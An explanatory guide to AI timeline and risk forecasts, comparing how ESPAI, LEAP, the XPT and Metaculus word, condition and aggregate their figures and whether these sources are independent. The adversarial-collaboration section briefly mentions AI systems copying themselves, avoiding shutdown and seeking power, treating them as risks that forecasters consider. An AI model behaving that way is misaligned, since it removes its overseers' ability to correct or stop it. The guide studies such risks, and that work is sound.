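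The warm-up questions look like a better explanation. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's working day, and then tried to name the hardest job, has a vivid idea of what "every occupation" includes. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last to be automated, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. AI researchers presumably know computing jobs best, and people tend to see the difficult parts of jobs they know well. But respondents never answered the HLMI question after the same warm-up, so this is a guess.

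AI Impacts also estimated a date a third way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they joined it and extending that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This gives the HLMI date some support, although the projection covers one research area at a time and assumes a constant rate of progress.

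Adamczewski thinks the two questions are two framings of one question, and that publishing them separately lets people choose the answer they prefer. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He would publish a single forecast that weights the two questions equally, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* presented his analysis as a correction to the usual account, and the person who posted it offered to bet against people with much shorter timelines.

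Merging the questions is only one of the changes behind the 2073 date. Adamczewski also takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of their mean, which he says has a large effect on the numbers. He has moderate confidence in merging the questions, but very low confidence that using the median is an improvement.

Treating the gap as ordinary disagreement that an average can settle is also a problem. In the individual answers on FAOL for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found a large group close to 0% and another close to 100%. A combined date around the end of the century sits between these groups and describes neither well. He acknowledges the objection that expert opinion on this may simply be unstable. He replies that anyone who refuses to merge HLMI with FAOL for that reason should also refuse to merge the half of respondents who answered in years with the half who answered in probabilities,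 although the survey does merge these halves.

AI Impacts has kept every version of its questions because the early rounds showed that wording mattered, and it reports how the answers differ between versions alongside the results. Grace and colleagues count these wording effects as evidence that even the group's combined answers are not an accurate guide to the dates.

Wording effects matter less when comparing answers to the same question across rounds, since any bias from the wording is probably similar each time. Comparing answers to a reworded question with answers to the original is much riskier. A separate team's 2019 follow-up survey defined HLMI differently, and according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with ESPAI's.

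### LEAP's date is conditional

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of LEAP's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's published dates, including the median of 2050, are conditional on this happening.

So 2050 is a conditional median. It leaves out the 20% chance that no such majority exists before 2100. A date from ESPAI includes the possibility that HLMI comes after 2100 or never, and has to be later for that reason alone. To put LEAP's figures in the same form, multiply each conditional chance by 80%. For any year $t$ before 2100:

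$$P(T \le t) = P(T < 2100) \times P(T \le t \mid T < 2100)$$

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The same method gives a 25% chance by about 2042.

The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by 2047. If their answers were spread out like the experts', their unconditional median would be around 2054 or 2055.

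The conversion changes how LEAP compares with ESPAI. Adamczewski's rerun of the original method on the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. That implies a 75% to 80% chance before 2100, close to LEAP's 80%. The conditional median for HLMI, the year by which half of that probability has accumulated, is about 2041.

| | Median, counting "after 2100 or never" | Median if it happens before 2100 |
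|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | 2047 | About 2041 |
| LEAP 2026, experts on AGI | About 2057 | 2050 |

The two groups are about ten years apart in either column. The headline dates, 2047 for ESPAI and 2050 for LEAP, make them seem to nearly agree. With ESPAI's newest date for HLMI, 2042, the gap appears to be eight years but is about fifteen after conversion to the same form.

This makes the puzzle from the definitions worse. HLMI is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, so LEAP's date should be the earlier of the two, but after the conversion it is even later than it looked. ESPAI's occupation result may explain this, because LEAP's definition also describes AGI through occupations. If thinking about whole jobs pushes people toward later dates, as it may have done in ESPAI, then LEAP's date should fall between ESPAI's dates for tasks and for occupations, and at 2057 it does. LEAP's date may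 also be later because panelists had to allow time for their colleagues to agree.

LEAP's panelists named years, so they are more comparable to the half of ESPAI's 2023 respondents whose HLMI date was 2040 than to the half whose date was 2057. Comparing them with the 2040 half widens the gap between the surveys again. Adjusting for ESPAI's assumption that science continues undisrupted narrows it, because some LEAP panelists may have included the chance of a disaster in their 20%.

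All these conversions are approximate, because the panelist with LEAP's median answer on whether AGI arrives before 2100 may not be the one with the median answer on the date. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it, in the same order, a 30%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances by 2050 are about 29%, 64% and 20%, with a median of 29%.

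Multiplying the medians would be exact if the people most confident of AGI before 2100 also expected it earliest, since the same person would then be in the middle on both questions. Some pattern like this seems likely, so the 2057 date is probably off by a few years. But panelists disagree a lot. On LEAP's first questions, disagreement among them made up about half of the variation that Murphy and colleagues measured. The institute could remove the problem by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median.

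Similar arithmetic can't turn the panel's vote into a date for AGI itself, because LEAP did not publish how long panelists expect the panel to take to recognise AGI. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks most of her colleagues will need four years to accept it should answer 2049. The vote also affects the 80% figure. Someone who gives AGI an 85% chance before 2100, expects the panel to recognise it 92% of the time, and sees a 10% risk of a false announcement if it hasn't arrived should answer about 80%. Over 74 years, these corrections probably cancel out to within a few points. The delay matters more for the median year.

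### What LEAP's "23% chance of rapid progress" measured

When the institute published LEAP's first results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cancer treatments on its own. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that LEAP had never asked experts for that probability, only to predict what share of panelists would pick each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

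The percentage of panelists who choose an outcome is a different quantity from the probability of that outcome, and the same beliefs can give three different numbers depending on how someone reads the question. For example, a panelist might think rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. She could answer 20% (her probability of rapid progress), 30% (the average share she expects to choose "rapid") or 15% (the share she thinks most likely).

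- Her probability of rapid progress is 20%, and so is her probability that "rapid" will be the most popular choice.
- The share of the panel she expects on average is $0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 15\%$, or 30%.
- The share she thinks most likely is 15%.

According to one critic, LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards the panelist for answering 30%. Converting a published share into a probability of rapid progress requires knowing how much of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if rapid progress happens and if it doesn't. With this panelist's expectations, an answer of 23% would correspond to about an 11% chance of rapid progress. If she expected only 5% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, the same answer would correspond to about a 21% chance.

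Respondents may not have done any of this calculation. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had answered with his own probability. A footnote in the institute's report also described the answers as probabilities, so others probably made the same mistake. The 23% therefore mixes forecast shares and personal probabilities in unknown proportions.

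The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected less than that still had to choose one of the three scenarios. So "slow" covers every future with less progress than its scenario describes, and "rapid" every future with more.

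The institute accepted much of this. By early December 2025 it had reworded the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and it agreed to make clear that panelists were choosing the best match. Members of the team, some of them writing for themselves, defended the question's design. They argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, which would make a question about the scenario itself impossible to score, so the question asked about the panel's vote, which can be counted. They also argued that a panelist who will call any future "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of what the others will choose. They noted that this was one of 18 questions and that each of the report's main findings rests on several.

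Scoring is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not a reason to leave out the panelist's own probability. One critic suggested asking for both, and for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. With those three answers, a reader could separate what panelists think about AI from what they think about the panel. LEAP's later AGI question is easier to interpret because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. Panelists could still have answered with their own probability that AGI will exist, but that number should be much closer to the one the question asked for.

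### A checklist for converting a published figure

1. Find the exact question, and look for any note saying that the source has corrected its description of the results.
2. Decide whether the number is a probability, a date or a share of people. Leave a share of people as it is unless the source also gives the information needed to turn it into a probability.
3. Look for a condition, such as "if AGI arrives before 2100" or "if science continues undisrupted". If the source gives the probability of the condition, multiply by it. If it doesn't, put the other figures under the same condition where possible, and otherwise note the difference beside the number.
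4. Check whether the forecast is for the event or for someone's later ruling that it has happened. A ruling date is probably later than the event, but don't subtract a delay the source hasn't published.
5. Turn each forecast into the chance by one or two fixed years, for example 2040 and 2050. LEAP's experts give about 40% by 2050 and ESPAI's 2023 respondents a little over 50% for HLMI, which shows the size of the disagreement better than two medians do.
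6. Use a straight line only between two published points that are fairly close together, and round the result. A date from this method, such as LEAP's 2057, is good to about five years at best.
7. Write down whether people gave years or probabilities. Where the source publishes both versions, keep both: for ESPAI's HLMI question in 2023 that means 2040 and 2057 as well as 2047.
8. Look in the same source for a second question about nearly the same event, as FAOL is to HLMI, and record its answer too. If the two differ by decades, treat either date as a rough indication only.
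9. Note how the source combined people's answers, because the median of several people's answers and the average of their probability curves can differ by years even when the answers are identical.

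## Compare the estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk

Published estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than AGI dates do. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a Forecasting Research Institute project the following year, a group of worried specialists gave 20% for a slightly broader outcome. Differences in wording explain part of the spread, as they did with dates, but a large disagreement remains.

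### What the XPT asked

The XPT used two definitions of harm. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction includes any case where AI reduces the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the medians, with the tournament's AI specialists as the experts:

| Harm from AI | Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
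| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Dividing each group's 2100 extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how often the group thinks an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, so the two groups are fairly close on how an AI catastrophe would end and disagree mainly about whether one will happen. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one from AI, at 4%, but put nuclear extinction at only 0.074%.

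### What ESPAI asked

ESPAI's 2023 respondents answered two kinds of question about risk. First, they assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and split 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. Each person then received one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Sandkühler and colleagues report these results:

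| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so the last outcome can't be more likely than the second, yet its median is twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the three extinction questions at random, so the wording must have caused most of the difference, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to picture.

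The first question's mean is only a little over half the second's. It should have been higher, because "extremely bad" covers other disasters as well as extinction, and because respondents could assume HLMI would exist. Having to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes may have reminded people how many other things could happen.

AI Impacts had also asked two of the extinction questions in 2022, and their means were almost the same in both years. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9% over the same period. If the December 2024 round's answers to these questions are available, they are better to use.

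### What Metaculus asked

Metaculus has several questions on the subject, and the probabilities from some of them have to be multiplied together. Its *Ragnarök* questions define a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post that reviews them, AI counts as the cause if the catastrophe results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".

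The latest values come from copies of the Metaculus site made between August and November 2025. The crowd gave a 35% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and, in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), a 28% chance that AI would be responsible if one happened. On another question in the series, listed beside *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), the crowd gave a 26% chance that an AI catastrophe would cut the population by at least 95%. Forty-four forecasters gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million, about 5% of today's.

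| Outcome by 2100 | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | | 35% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 35% × 28% | 9.8% |
| AI catastrophe that cuts the population by 95% | 9.8% × 26% | 2.5% |
| Extinction soon after that | 2.5% × 22% | 0.6% |

Forecasts on the same website therefore support both a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.6% chance of extinction from AI. The first is near the XPT experts' figure for catastrophe, and the second is near the superforecasters' figure for extinction. The last step is the weakest because few people answered that question and it isn't specific to AI. Unlike a virus, an AI might hunt down survivors.

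On a direct Metaculus question in October 2025, 76 forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, about three times the figure from the multiplication. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) also stood at 2%, with 142 forecasters. But a question on extinction from any cause by 2100 (jzima, 2017) stood at 1%. Metaculus's forecasters expect AGI within a decade or so, so extinction within five years of AGI would nearly always also be extinction by 2100 and can't be more likely. Rounding could explain most of this gap, since 1.4% and 1.6% would appear as 1% and 2%.

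The figures have been further apart than this. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gave 0.3% for extinction by 2100 and an implied 12.16% for a population fall of more than 95%. A second combined forecast that Metaculus published at the time implied 3.66%. The extinction and population-fall figures are not strictly contradictory, because 5% of humanity is still hundreds of millions of people. Forecasts on the conditional questions also change a lot. The 26% in the table above was 45% in a December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019). At 45%, the chance of a 95% fall would have been 4.4% instead of 2.5%.

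### Three reasons the numbers do not line up

ESPAI counts permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, while the XPT's extinction question does not. How much this matters depends on what someone expects a hostile AI to do. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's later project said its definition, which required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he expected from AI. He thought an AI could take over while the economy grew and many people stayed alive.

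Deadlines and conditions also differ. The XPT's 2100 figures include the chance that advanced AI never arrives this century. ESPAI's first question assumes that HLMI exists, and only one of its extinction questions has a deadline. The 100-year limit lowered ESPAI's mean only slightly, from 16.2% to 14.4%, but similar changes in the XPT, shown below, raised the superforecasters' figure severalfold.

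The third reason is the choice between mean and median, which matters much more here than for most probabilities. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as ESPAI's results for its main extinction question. "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" and "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" can therefore both accurately describe the same survey. Because Hadshar reports medians for the XPT, the fair comparison is with ESPAI's medians.

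### The adversarial collaboration

The XPT rewarded persuasive arguments, but superforecasters and experts did not converge after months of debate and millions of written words. Some participants later blamed the format, in which mixed teams met only after people had been working for months, nobody had to post, and the teams argued mostly in comment threads. One commenter on the results noted that about half of the experts had dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

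In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters and two specialists, and 11 "concerned" people, all specialists. The concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes.

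Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| | Concerned | Skeptics |
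|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

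An existential catastrophe here means either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The severe outcomes in the fifth row also include a halving of the population and a steep fall in human well-being.

Little of the small change in estimates between start and end came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4. The skeptics' estimates hardly changed.

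Participants also looked for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. A numerical example from the project shows what a good crux looks like. A concerned participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. These average out to her starting point:

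$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

A crux can therefore be worth a lot even though she can't say in advance which way it will move her.

One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would become somewhat less worried if AI progressed for years without one. But the organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between two typical participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

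The groups' other top cruxes had little in common. The concerned participants mostly chose questions about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics chose questions about lethal technologies and AI systems being caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities get far more attention, but they were weak cruxes for both groups. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds.

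Several skeptics objected to being portrayed as unworried. One wrote during the project that a 1% risk was high, and another put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because he counted himself as concerned too. After publication, a skeptic replied to a blogger's account of the study that the group broadly saw AI risk as serious and neglected, and thought that even 0.1% was frighteningly high. One of the two specialists among the skeptics also pointed out that the group included people who weren't superforecasters.

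Participants and commenters disagreed about what to conclude from the lack of movement in the estimates. A superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT but not in this project argued that a long, informal argument is probably weak if it fails to convince careful people who spend many hours on it. A participant replied that the organisers had chosen these superforecasters because they were already skeptical. Another commenter added that the superforecasters had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several concerned participants had records at least as good. The selection objection is correct for this project, but the XPT didn't choose its superforecasters for their skepticism, and they didn't change their estimates much either.

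### Testing the explanations for the gap

One explanation is that the groups start from different base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that nothing has ever wiped out humanity. The concerned participants began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. If this is right, the gap should shrink as the groups consider longer periods, because a slow process can still end badly. Hadshar's figures for AI-caused extinction show this pattern:

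| Period and condition | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2 |

The last two rows come from the unrewarded survey after the tournament, which only 23 experts answered. But the 1,000-year estimates in the adversarial collaboration follow the same pattern, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Later AGI dates explain little of the gap, because assuming AGI by 2070 reduces the ratio only slightly. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics were as confident as the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century. The groups disagreed about how quickly such systems would come to dominate the world, which the skeptics' median date put another four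 centuries away.

Another explanation is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a study of existential risk. Some evidence supports this, since about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. But ESPAI's invitation didn't mention risk, so if the XPT's experts were unusual only because of who volunteered, ESPAI's respondents should be close to the superforecasters. Their median was 5%, even with a 100-year limit. ESPAI also counts disempowerment, so its figure for extinction alone would be lower, but even a quarter of 5% is about three times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Worried volunteers therefore probably explain some of the gap but not most of it.

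Selection explains much more of the gap in the adversarial collaboration than in the XPT, because the organisers picked people from opposite ends of the debate. The concerned group's final estimate was 20%, about 170 times the skeptics' 0.12%, while the XPT experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. The collaboration's estimates show how far apart informed people can be, not what a typical expert or superforecaster thinks.

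The XPT's scoring gives some support to the lower estimates, because participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the figure for all superforecasters, but that top fifth was five people. The superforecasters' advantage at this came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with each other for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* acknowledges that it is still an open question whether accuracy over a few years goes with different views on long-run risk.

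Weak incentives are a third possible cause. Nobody can collect points for correctly predicting extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should say 0%. Even without extinction, Metaculus users have little reason to be careful with questions about 2100. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* guessed that Metaculus has a 6% chance of existing in 2100 and that a user has a 1% chance of being alive then, which together put the chance of receiving the points below one in a thousand.

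This is probably not the main cause of the low estimates, because the gap hardly shrinks for catastrophes that leave most people alive. The XPT experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and still almost six times for a catastrophe. The XPT's long-range rewards also didn't depend on anyone surviving, because participants earned them by predicting each other's forecasts. On Metaculus, poor incentives seem more likely to make forecasts careless than to push them all toward zero. Carelessness would also help explain why forecasts on different Metaculus questions contradict each other.

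A last possibility is that people aren't used to expressing very small probabilities. Sandkühler and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. This lends some support to the kind of criticism made in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to how ESPAI frames its extinction question. A researcher who types 5% may mean only that she can't rule extinction out. Sandkühler and colleagues expect a smaller effect among AI researchers, who are used to numbers and have often thought about the subject. AI Impacts could measure the effect by giving the same examples to a random half of ESPAI's respondents.

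## Check whether the sources are independent

Agreement among three sources is stronger evidence than a single source only if each could have been wrong independently. If the same people forecast for all three, or everyone worked from the same chart, one mistake can lead all three to the same wrong number.

Suppose two sources each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and both say yes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree they are right about 84% of the time (49 out of 58). If one source copies the other, their shared answer is right 70% of the time, the same as one source alone. If it copies on half of the questions and answers independently on the rest, they are right about 75% of the time when they agree.

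Sources on AI fall somewhere between these cases. Some people forecast for several of them, and nearly everyone who forecasts AI follows the same news. The shared information probably matters more than the shared forecasters, but it is harder to document.

### People who appear in more than one source

The clearest cases of overlap come from small teams that publish their members' records. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists Juan Cambeiro as both a Good Judgment superforecaster and a Metaculus analyst. Jonathan Mann is a superforecaster and a professional forecaster on INFER, a public forecasting platform. Another member came second in a 2021 Metaculus tournament and ranked first of all time on INFER as of February 2024. The same person's judgment can therefore influence forecasts from Metaculus, a superforecaster panel and Samotsvety, although these records don't show who answered AGI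 questions in each place.

Some forecasters also work on well-known reports. 80,000 Hours notes that Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, worked on the AI 2027 project, which gave roughly a 25% chance that superhuman AI programmers would arrive in 2027. Anyone who cites Samotsvety and AI 2027 as two sources is counting some of his judgment twice. Lennart Heim, whom RAND interviewed for *Forecasting Like a Pro*, earned "Pro Forecaster" status on RAND's public platform and spent 2024 and 2025 researching the computing power that advanced AI needs. He would therefore qualify for both a forecaster panel and an expert survey.

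The XPT and LEAP share organisers and probably some members. Philip Tetlock is a coauthor of the LEAP paper, and his team published a sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, for a project that matches the XPT's design and was probably the XPT under an earlier name. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues invited 67 superforecasters through the company Good Judgment, and 60 took part. There are few superforecasters, so some of the 60 had probably also taken part in the XPT, but how many is unknown. Most of LEAP's participants from the general public came from the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier projects.

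LEAP and ESPAI recruit from overlapping populations, but shared respondents can't do much to make the two sources agree. LEAP's invitees included researchers with top-rated papers at leading AI conferences. Of the panel's 76 computer scientists, 23 had recently had such a paper at NeurIPS or ICLR, two of the venues AI Impacts uses to recruit for ESPAI, so AI Impacts probably e-mailed many of them too. At ESPAI's 10% response rate, two or three of the 23 would have answered. Even if all 152 computer scientists and industry employees on LEAP's panel had received the e-mail and a third had replied, those who replied would make up about 3% of ESPAI's 1,580 respondents and 15% of LEAP's 339 experts.

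On Metaculus, even a small overlap with other sources could matter because recent forecasts get more weight. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, a few dozen active users who also belong to panels or forecasting teams could account for about half of the total weight.

Nobody seems to have published a full count of the people who forecast in more than one of these sources. The individual cases show that some people do, but not how many.

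### The kind of person each source attracts

Two sources with no members in common can still attract the same kind of person, or miss the same kind.

LEAP gives the best measurements of this, because its organisers compared respondents with invitees. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents, though Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety or existential risk. Employees of the leading AI developers made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

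The organisers corrected for both imbalances by raking, a standard polling method that gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups until the sample matches the invited population on several traits. This cut the share with effective altruism ties to 12% and raised the share from leading developers to 16%. The main results hardly changed, which suggests that neither imbalance caused them. But raking assumes that the people who answered are typical of their group. The few employees of leading developers on the panel now represent a much larger number who didn't reply, and who may have been busier or less free to talk about unreleased systems.

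ESPAI probably has the same gap, as its own team has warned. 80,000 Hours thinks company leaders can see the next generation of AI systems better than anyone, although they also have reasons to exaggerate. If employees know something useful that outsiders don't, LEAP and ESPAI would both miss it, and their agreement would hide the mistake.

A panel that grows through referrals probably has less varied views than its size suggests, because people usually recommend colleagues whose work they know. LEAP's organisers let invited experts recommend others, which added 172 invitees. Of those who enrolled, the organisers excluded only seven for failing to meet the criteria. The XPT relied on volunteers and let anyone with an e-mail address sign up, although independent analysts then chose the experts.

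For Metaculus, there are impressions but no comparable figures. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. When another article listed Metaculus among experts' predictions, a reader objected that anyone can forecast there. The writers agreed to make this clearer but still thought Metaculus worth citing, because its record compares well with those of many experts.

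| Source | Who is overrepresented or missing | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Probably too many people with a strong interest in AI | An outside impression, without figures |
| ESPAI | Too few researchers at leading AI companies | The survey team's own warning |
| XPT experts | Many people already working on existential risk: 44% had spent over 200 hours on it in the previous year, against 11% of superforecasters | Participants' own reports |
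| LEAP experts | Before reweighting, too many with effective altruism ties and too few from leading AI companies | Counted against the list of invitees |
| Superforecasters | Accurate on geopolitics, but few AI specialists | Follows from how they qualify |
| Samotsvety | Forecasters who follow AI closely | An outside impression, supported by the team's work on AI |

An interest in AI can make a group better informed as well as biased. Someone may expect AGI soon because she spends all day with enthusiasts, or she may have become interested in AI because she noticed early how fast it was improving. The table therefore can't show which source is right, but it shows which ones might be wrong in the same direction, most obviously Metaculus and Samotsvety.

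### How the same information reaches everyone

LEAP prints background figures beside its questions, which helps panelists who don't know the subject but also starts everyone from the same number. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and coauthor of the LEAP paper, explains his method in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. One question asked what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide, and gave a baseline of 0.27% for late 2024. Mayland assumed the share would double every year, which gave his forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. If the printed baseline had been half the true share, both forecasts would have been half what they should have been.

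Forecasters given the same baseline can still disagree. The median expert forecast 20% for 2030 and the median superforecaster 8%, from the same 0.27%. But a shared baseline can introduce an error that no comparison within the panel will detect. LEAP's question about the share of US work hours that generative AI assists gave a baseline of 2%, from an early version of a working paper. A later version put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030 and the median member of the public 10%. Anyone in either group who multiplied up from the printed 2% probably ended up too low.

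Public statements may not influence all forecasters equally. When Mayland, one of the panelists, forecast whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, the largest influence on him was a statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, while the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. He had expected other panelists to give the statement more weight, and noted that forecasters don't all have the same information.

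Forecasters also read each other's work. The XPT teams that discussed Metaculus's AGI median are one example. The tournament was also designed to encourage sharing, and *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had an incentive to write reasons that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. This may well have improved the forecasts, but it also means that the XPT's final medians come from people who had spent months trying to influence each other's opinions. LEAP takes some of its question ideas from prediction platforms, so a panelist can sometimes look up a crowd's answer to a similar question.

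All of the groups are also exposed to the same models and reports. Sarma and colleagues write that two models are shaping expectations about AI in research, industry and government: Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparison with biology, and Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI progress could speed up. There is no record of how many ESPAI respondents or Metaculus users relied on these models, but it seems very likely that some did.

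Combining a panel's forecasts with a model can also make one source look like two. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with inputs to a model by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. With Epoch's default inputs, which extrapolate past trends, the model gives a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. Someone could put the XPT's forecasts into the same model and get another date. That date would depend on the XPT for its inputs and on Epoch for everything else, so it wouldn't be an independent source.

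Reviews can also make one source look like several. Sarma and colleagues and 80,000 Hours both give 2047 as the expert survey's date for HLMI. Both take the figure from ESPAI's 2023 round, so they add no independent evidence for that date.

### A dated case: Hypermind in 2022

Dates can show whether one forecast could have influenced another. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a crowd forecasting platform, of how well AI would do by the middle of 2023 on two benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). He published his own forecasts on 17 July 2022. Hypermind's forecasts closed on 14 August, so its forecasters could have read his numbers and reasoning before they finished.

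He had even told them that their median for MMLU, then 72.5%, looked wrong, because combining two existing techniques should already give 74.2%. Hypermind's final MMLU forecasts were still well below his, and the actual result was far above their range. If the forecasters read his post, most of them didn't follow it.

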